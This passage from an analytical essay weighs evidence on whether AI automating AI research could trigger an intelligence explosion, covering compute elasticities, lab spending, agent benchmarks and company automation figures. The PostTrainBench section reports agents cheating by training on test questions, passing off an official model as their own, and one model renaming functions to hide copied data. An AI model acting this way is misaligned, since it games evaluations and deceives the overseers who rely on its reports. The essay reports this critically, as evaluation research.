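| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | No limit |

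The second row matches an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which calculates that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so that a year's progress would take about 12 days. So even if labour and compute are complements, an elasticity only slightly below 1 could allow an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, though the limit would eventually stop the acceleration. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace.

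Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared staff pay with chip rental prices from 2014 to 2024, and asked whether compute per employee rose as chips became cheaper relative to staff. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

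The first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The second model assumes that laboratories need experiments nearly as large as their best AI models, so experiments become more expensive as those models grow. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

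An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity measured in units of compute is then 2. Suppose also that the largest training runs have grown a hundredfold. Each researcher can then run only as many full-sized experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The elasticity measured in full-sized experiments is 0, because the number per researcher hasn't changed even though their price has.

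Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of full-sized experiments a company could run therefore never changed in their data. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second equation, which pushes the estimated elasticity towards zero. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

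The first estimate also varies with the choice of data and method. It stayed above 2 when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind, where their wage data was best, but fell to 1.49 when they used only the years since 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently. They describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar, although in their own model an elasticity below 1 would make a software-only explosion implausible.

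A reader commenting on Davidson's post about compute bottlenecks offers some evidence that labour and compute are not strong complements in AI research. If they were, the scarcer one should have nearly stopped progress as their ratio changed by orders of magnitude, and it hasn't. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple model, but less so if the scarce input is full-sized experiments. These have become more expensive as models have grown, so their number may have changed much less.

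Smaller experiments could ease the shortage. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A constant reduction like this wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's estimate, but AI researchers who kept finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests could keep increasing the number of useful experiments. The results on Transformers suggest that this will be hard for the most valuable discoveries, because their benefits look smaller in small tests.

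Ho and Whitfill think researchers could settle more of this with experiments than with further statistical analysis. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what each team discovers. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human researchers.

### Where the chips are working

Company spending shows how much compute goes into experiments today. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on research compute with the cost of training the models they released.

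| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. OpenAI also spent about $2 billion running models for users in 2024. The shares for the two Chinese companies are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate training costs from model sizes and chip prices. One video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's total, and without it the company's share would be close to OpenAI's.

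Companies wouldn't spend so much on experiments if a few clever researchers could do without them, so the spending supports the view that compute matters a great deal to research. It doesn't show how large the experiments have to be. It also suggests that followers could save money by skipping experiments whose results they already know. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's share doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it.

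If OpenAI had found a much better method in 2024, it could have reassigned the chips it used for other research and trained with about ten times as much compute as it used for its released models. The increase might have been somewhat larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs. But training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase is only about a year and a half of normal growth.

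Even chips in final training runs do much less arithmetic than they could. Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies' chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed in the main stage of training. Running them at full speed would therefore provide a further three- to sevenfold gain at most, and engineers are unlikely to get all of it. Combining this gain with the use of chips reserved for experiments could give a developer 30 to 70 times as much computing for one project. An increase of a thousandfold or more would have to come from the new algorithm itself.

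## What controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research show

Better algorithms can get more out of existing chips, and in the intelligence explosion model, AI systems are expected to take over the search for them. Researchers have tested how well AI systems do this by setting a fixed task, a budget and a baseline for comparison. Most of these tests use agents that write code, run experiments and try again without human help.

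### Why agents win short contests and lose long ones

*RE-Bench*, by Wijk and colleagues at METR (2024), set seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. AI agents running on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview attempted the problems, as did 61 human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high. The agents could test ideas more than ten times faster than people, but they gained less from extra time.

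METR (2026) turned this crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. METR concluded that people now need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to cut the time by another 1 percent.

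METR then ran six models as agents, spending up to $10,000 per run, to see whether they could beat the record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4 percent.

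The horizons depend heavily on what human work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost may well be above $2,500, because METR couldn't count all the time contributors spent reading and discussing ideas, or the earlier research they drew on. The agents also wasted money. They had 32 chips available at all times, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. But a cheaper setup would probably not have improved their best results, since progress had slowed long before the money ran out.

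An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget does not deliver twice the gain when a laboratory runs it twice. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these quickly and cheaply and then have little left to find, while people go on to discover other kinds.

Forecasts that rely on millions of copies of an agent depend on how gains scale with spending. The newer models' gains grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added a similar amount. If that pattern continued, a thousand times as much agent labour on one problem would add only about ten times the gain from one doubling. Spreading the copies over many problems would help, but a hardware overhang that supplied more copies of the same agent would still bring much less than a proportional gain. A better model might find kinds of improvement that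 the old one couldn't.

The study's results for human contributors are more favorable to the intelligence explosion model. The cost of each 1 percent improvement stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equation, this puts β near zero, which means that a team of fixed size could keep improving the software at the same percentage rate. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the estimates of effort are rough. Costs had also risen earlier in the contest, from about $200 per 1 percent at first, when improvements cost less because contributors were mostly borrowing techniques other researchers had already developed.

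### How a 52-fold gain and a 1 percent gain fit together

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a far more dramatic result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

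The two results are compatible if Anthropic's code started far from its best possible speed. The NanoGPT agents started from code that dozens of people had been improving for almost two years. Those people had achieved a 33-fold speed-up since the contest began, with the early gains coming largely from known techniques. A model trained on descriptions of most of those techniques can apply them in hours.

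METR saw this happen in runs that it left out of its main results. It had started some agents from a record set in November 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then did so. For the main study, METR chose a later starting point and checked that the models had not learned the records that followed.

Anthropic's test is still good evidence of progress, because the task stayed the same while the result improved about 17-fold in eleven months. Applying known techniques quickly is also a large part of engineering. But the human figure is only the time needed for a fourfold gain, so it doesn't show how far an expert could get in a month. Experts have also already worked extensively on a laboratory's most important training code, so it probably resembles the NanoGPT record more than the code in the test. A 52-fold gain on that code would cut the cost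 of training a new model by 98 percent, whereas a 1.5 percent gain would hardly be noticeable.

Agents do sometimes improve on the best human work. According to an earlier note by METR (2026), AI agents had been credited with four recent records on the speedrun's leaderboard by April 2026. The contest's maintainer reviewed the new agents' ideas for METR and judged that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's was fit to include. He particularly liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs. But he described most of the changes as fiddling with settings, and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings.

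### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger part of AI development. The agents had to carry out post-training, which turns a model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small model that had not been post-trained, one benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. The full test covers four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, tool use, writing and medical advice.

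The comparison group is the official versions, which the models' own developers post-trained and released. The table combines the original scores with later ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026). The last column shows how much of the score gap between the untrained models and the official versions each agent closed.

| Who or what did the post-training | Average score | Share of the distance covered |
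|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Nobody, but the model sees a few worked examples first | 18.1% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2, using the TrainExplorer system | 39.0% | 72% |
| The models' developers | 51.1% | 100% |

The third row shows that the early progress is less impressive than it looks. The untrained models often gave the right answer in the wrong format, and a few examples fixed much of that without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 percent fairly easily by teaching the right format, and thought further gains would need more advanced methods. The best agents have since passed 30 percent but remain well behind the developers on competition mathematics and creative writing.

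The developers' official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours, far more than the agents had. But each agent had to improve only one score, while the developers were making general assistants. This helps explain why agents sometimes beat the developers. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling other programs correctly, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version.

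The agents could train the models however they chose, but they all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They wrote many versions of the same kind of program, with different data and settings. Claude Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five hours, and many agents finished well before the time limit.

TrainExplorer is designed to correct this habit. It gives the agents a library drawn from more than 300 research papers, has them choose several possible strategies before they start, and then lets them change only one part of the training process at a time. Using the same model, GLM-5.2, it scored 39.0 percent, while the ordinary Claude Code system scored 31.7 percent. The agents also switched strategy 37.5 percent of the time instead of 9.5 percent. So at least part of the weakness comes from how people set agents up, and a laboratory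 could reduce it without a better model. But the improvement came from human research papers and a procedure that people designed.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, and one submitted the official version of a model as its own work. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the original study, also had the most flagged violations, 12 in 84 runs. In one run, it renamed functions in a way that disguised the copied questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the answers to the program-calling test, the test on which it beat Google. Runs that an AI judge identifies as cheating get the untrained model's score, but the judge can make mistakes, so that win deserves some caution.

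Cheating would be a serious problem in a self-improving laboratory. If agents trained the next generation of AI researchers to do well on a flawed test, scores could rise while research ability did not improve, and the next generation might be no better at noticing the flaw. The NanoGPT agents showed a milder form of this problem. One trick they used was to freeze part of the model just before it reached the target, which the maintainer rejected as too brittle.

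### Research that no quick score can judge

In a test closer to open-ended research, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with each other. Methods were scored by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

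The work went well beyond adjusting settings, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. Although the score was nearly perfect, the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, so much of the practical problem remained unsolved.

Human reviewers, rather than an automatic score, have judged some research by AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at choosing goals.

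Agents probably do better on the other tasks because a computer can score those quickly. When scoring an attempt takes minutes, an agent can make hundreds of attempts and keep the best, even if most of its ideas are poor. Developers can also train models on many such tasks. But it may take months to find out whether a question was worth asking, and experts may never agree, so agents get much less practice at choosing questions and much less feedback when they choose badly.

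Judgement may be improving too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had chosen a direction that proved to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor, a score of 50 percent doesn't mean that a model's judgement equals a researcher's. The improvement between models is more informative, provided that the judge doesn't simply prefer answers from models more like itself.

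Anthropic argues that weak judgement need not slow progress much, because great new ideas are rare and most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. But Gundlach and colleagues found that two large changes account for most of the gain in language models' efficiency since 2012, which is one reason to doubt this argument. If they are right, agents that are excellent at small improvements could speed up most of the work but contribute only a minor share of the gains. Better engineering would also let researchers test more large ideas, though, so small and large improvements aren't fully separate.

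### People working with AI

In most of these tests, the agent works without human help once it has started, although nearly all real AI research still combines human and AI work. METR points out that a person who uses AI sensibly should do at least as well as either could alone. That isn't guaranteed, because people can misjudge when AI is helping.

In METR's 2025 randomised trial, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task, and the tools mostly ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it.

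The trial measured software maintenance rather than AI research, and the models it tested are now old. In a 2026 follow-up, METR thought AI was probably helping programmers more than before, but considered its data weak. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks they most wanted it for, so the experiment tended to miss the work where AI helped most. The first trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, which is a problem for any estimate that relies on their impressions.

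If agents do the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the answers, the human work limits how fast research can go, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. If that work takes 5 percent of a researcher's time today, research could go up to 20 times as fast, provided there are enough chips for the experiments and judging each result takes no longer than before. Checking could take much longer if agents cheat or produce hundreds of small changes of doubtful value.

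Even if AI research needs human judgement, progress could still be concentrated in one firm. A single laboratory could employ a few hundred excellent researchers, give each thousands of agents and keep the results secret. But the laboratory would then depend on its staff, who could resign, object or join a competitor.

### The part of the loop that the tests leave out

In an intelligence explosion, an improved AI system has to do the next round of research better than the last system did. None of these tests includes that step. The NanoGPT model has 124 million parameters and can't do research at all. The models in PostTrainBench are larger, but no agent hands over its work to the model it has trained, and the agent is no better at the end than at the start.

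Comparing successive models on a fixed test shows that newer agents do better, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result. An agent that scores 36 percent on PostTrainBench instead of 23 percent might save a laboratory months, or almost no time if the laboratory was waiting for chips or for a long training run.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents at roughly 9 percent per point, and they think it has been rising. But the 9 percent figure is based on engineers' reported productivity gains, and the programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own.

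A direct test would give similar research teams the same chips and time but different generations of AI model, then compare how much each team improved a new model. Researchers would then need to check that the improvements still worked at full scale. METR says that even a simpler experiment, comparing people with and without AI on problems like NanoGPT, would be very informative but difficult to organise. A full-scale version would be harder still, because a company would have to make some of its researchers work with an outdated model for months while its competitors used their best.

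## What AI companies' own records show

Without such an experiment, outsiders have to rely on the figures that companies publish about their own research. A feedback loop requires both automation, meaning that AI does the research, and acceleration, meaning that the research goes faster as a result. Most of the figures measure how much of the research is automated, and fewer measure how much faster it goes.

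### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic published a detailed set of figures in September 2026, in a post called *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research on a scale from AL0 to AL5 that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives these definitions:

| Level | How people and AI divide the work |
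|---|---|
| AL0 | AI takes no part |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without a person |

In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 1 percent in March. More than 90 percent of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Leads" overstates Claude's role, since a person still chooses the task and watches over it when Claude leads.

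Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped to rate its own share of the work. A modest bias in the ratings could not turn 1 percent into 26, so the rise is probably real, but its effect on the speed of research is much less clear. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work. It could also be smaller, because Claude may lead some tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If staff complete the same 100 tasks as before and agents add 35 minor ones, Claude leads 26 percent of the tasks without saving anyone time.

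About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so the agents probably outnumber the people several times over. Human review of their code holds the agents back, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Automated monitoring doesn't seem to, because programs check every action the agents take, usually within seconds, and pass only about 50 cases a week to people.

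Anthropic has reasons to want a high figure, which would help it sell Claude and persuade the public to take rapid AI progress seriously. When it assesses the dangers of automated research, however, a low figure suits it better, because a model that seems less dangerous is easier to release. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. The evaluators could then check the ratings against the original records, which readers of the published index cannot do.

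### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's index, OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

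This claim is about how hard a task AI can do, whereas Anthropic's index measures how much of the work AI does. A system could qualify as an intern and still do very little of a company's research. OpenAI also made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

The post also includes a chart of how much the median OpenAI researcher uses coding agents each day, which Willison (2026) calls the best illustration of how rapidly such work grew there in 2026. The median is a good measure because a few enthusiasts can't raise it by themselves. But agent use is an input to research, and a researcher can run agents all day without discovering anything.

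The same problem affects a figure that OpenAI gave in July, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. The share of research compute used to run internal coding agents grew a hundredfold over six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so the increase is good evidence that its managers think agents have become much more useful, though it doesn't show whether they are right.

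Fortune (2026) calls the post an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading company. The magazine also quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, which makes the post look less like pure advertising. According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. At least three leading developers are therefore automating their research at the same time. This is weak evidence against the idea that one laboratory will reach full self-improvement long before the others, because the three descriptions are too different to show who is ahead.

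### From more code to faster research

Estimates of how much AI helps the people who use it vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code merged per contributor per day in spring 2026, compared with 2021 to 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic | Own output with AI, as judged by 130 research staff | About 4 times as much (median) |
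| METR | Own productivity with AI, as judged by technical workers in early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |

The first row is a count and the others are opinions, but it only measures the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how eight times as much code would affect research output as a whole. He assumed each line was as useful and concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. In all of these models, coding agents alone had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's total output. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

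The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. In one common model, if coding accounts for half of research, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research. If coding accounts for a third, the same increase in code gives twice the research. If AI also takes twice as many lines to do the same job, these gains fall to 2 and 1.6 times. AI-written code is often wordy, so Kwa's assumption that it is equally concise matters a great deal.

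Surveys avoid the problem of counting code, but people are poor judges of their own speed, as the programmers in METR's trial showed. Small samples make surveys even less reliable. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its conclusion about automated research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees gave a worrying answer, as many as one in six of all staff might have done so. METR (2026) also criticised the survey's wording and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had automated all of it, which bears directly on the intelligence explosion.

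More productive staff would not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on compute. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and also questions the fourfold figure. It estimates that a fivefold speed-up of the staff's work would double the pace, or about an eightfold speed-up under a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last column below shows how much a true fourfold gain would speed up progress under each estimate, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of productivity.

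| Whose estimate | Productivity gain needed to double the pace of progress | Pace of progress if staff are 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40-fold | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project | About 8-fold | 1.6 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5-fold | 1.8 times |

### The twofold test

The pace stays below double in every row. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's summary in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety and testing report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI.

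This is the most relevant finding any of the companies has published, because it concerns the speed of research rather than the amount of AI involved. However, it is the company's judgement of its own product. If Redwood Research's estimate is right, a fairly small rise in productivity, from fourfold to fivefold, would change the result.

Attributing progress to AI is difficult. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that Anthropic's models had begun improving faster on the company's own version of that index. Anthropic credited advances by its human researchers, but those researchers were using Claude every day, and it is hard to know which of their ideas they would have found, or had time to test, without it.

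A doubling of research speed is also the wrong test of whether a loop is sustaining itself, because research could jump to twice its old speed and stay there without accelerating further. A rise from 1.2 times the old speed to 1.4 and then 1.7 would fail the test, though it could be the start of an intelligence explosion.

### A steady rise in ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check from outside the companies. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Since then the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate. Epoch put that rate at about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, and at 14 points a year since September 2024 in data up to September 2026.

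The timing doesn't fit a feedback loop. The index sped up ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time of the speedup, Claude wrote almost none of the company's code. As Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, the index kept rising at much the same rate.

Ramez Naam, who made the objection from complexity, draws a sceptical conclusion from the same period in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He reads the models' results on real research tasks from OpenAI as flat. If he is right, that is a more serious problem for the explosion account than a steady overall index, because the loop depends specifically on research ability. But AI can speed up a laboratory without passing those tests if people can do the parts it fails.

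METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete shows a similar pattern for early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for tasks that models complete half the time, though well within the margin of error. For tasks they complete 80 percent of the time, it was on the trend or slightly below. He estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 40-hour tasks half the time, but METR couldn't have confirmed this because its longest task takes 30 hours.

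A steady index is only moderate evidence against a loop, because a recent change of pace would be hard to see. Epoch's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, runs from 151.5 to 158.4 points, a range equal to about six months of normal progress. Research also takes time to affect the index. The models released in September 2026 came largely from research done before Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's work.

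A fast-rising index would not prove that a loop exists either. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. The next table applies that estimate to the usual figures for growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

| Source of progress | Growth per year | Points added per year |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 4- to 5-fold | 9 to 10.5 |
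| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 7 |
| Both | 12- to 15-fold | 16 to 17.5 |

These ordinary sources would account for slightly more than the whole rise. The better algorithms can be explained without a loop too, because the companies' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. A company that doubles or triples its research budget every year should expect fast progress even if its AI systems contribute nothing to the research. To detect a loop, one would have to show that progress was outpacing the growth of compute and staff.

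The opposite mistake, overlooking a contribution from AI labour, is also possible. If training compute has grown more slowly since 2024, when developers stopped publishing much about it, AI labour could have made up the difference and kept the index on its trend.

If AI doubled the pace of software progress, algorithmic efficiency would rise ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the index would rise by another 7 points a year. This extra gain would take about a year to match the margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro, though it might be detectable sooner in the combined scores of several models.

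### Fifteen percent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop directly instead of relying on the overall pace. Their threshold of 15 percent more research productivity per index point comes from a model in which acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1.

- The returns to research effort, r, which they put at 1, with efficiency and effort both tripling every year.
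- The gain in research effort from each additional point on Epoch's index, which is unknown.
- The response of the index to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5. This is the same estimate as 15 points for a tenfold improvement, expressed in natural logarithms.

For the loop to sustain itself in this model, a one-point higher score must therefore make research more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more productive by more than that amount.

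The estimate of what has happened so far starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between those two models, Anthropic's engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, research would have needed to become about twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

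Changing one assumption at a time shows how secure the result is. (The percentages are logarithmic, like those in the original calculation, so compounding makes the larger ones slightly higher.)

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour is only a third of research | 15% | 3% |
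| Algorithms improve 2-fold a year | 24% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the latest 8 points | 15% | 17% |

The second and third rows are quite likely closer to the truth than the first. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and they note that a gain in people's productivity raises research output by less, because labour is only one input to research.

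The tenfold rate for algorithms, the highest of the estimates cited, would put the loop above the threshold, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the calculation. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and training compute grew fourfold, an index that gains 15 points for every tenfold increase in the two combined should have risen by 24 points a year. It rose by 14 or 15. Lowering the assumed gain per tenfold increase to match the actual rise brings the threshold back up to about 12 percent.

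The last row is harder to dismiss. An average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest one, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's index, most of the growth in AI-led work came after February 2026, which also suggests a late rise. So the loop was probably too weak on average to sustain itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it could have been considerably stronger by the end.

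Cunningham and colleagues also outline a method that doesn't depend on how productive people feel. It treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Older research implies that a one-point improvement is worth about 15 to 30 percent more copies. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI gives the gain in research effort per point. At the higher value, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At the lower value, even the entire budget would not quite be enough. These values come from earlier models, and they could be too low if a better model can do research that no number of weaker copies could do. The companies don't publish the share of their budgets that goes to running AI for research, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase in six months shows how quickly it can change.

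## What the spread of AI across firms and countries shows

If one company's AI systems were already improving themselves in a strong feedback loop, its models' lead over other companies' models should be growing. Public test scores show no such trend, but they cover only released models.

### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score.

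The lead passes between companies less often than the median implies, because many new leaders replaced a model from the same developer. A later table of record-holders from Epoch AI also has 17 changes, and only nine of them moved the lead to a different company.

| Company | Times its models took the lead | Share of the time in the lead, February 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 80% |
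| Anthropic | 3 | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 5% |

OpenAI's three longest spells in the lead during this period lasted about 200, 216 and 180 days. If its lead were compounding, the latest of these should have been the longest, but it was the shortest.

Some of the changes are too small to mean much. In the later table, Claude Fable 5 overtakes GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but in the data behind the earlier count it trails by 0.3 points. Both differences are well within the margin of error. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

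The turnover is fairly good evidence that nobody has pulled away yet, but weak evidence about what happens later. The explosion account predicts a widening lead once AI has taken over most of a laboratory's research, and in August 2026 Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's. Frequent changes in the lead also fit the idea that laboratories learn from one another. In Burtsev's equations, such learning can sustain an acceleration that no single laboratory could. But laboratories with similar chips and similarly trained staff would stay close together even if they learned nothing from each other.

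### How far behind the followers are

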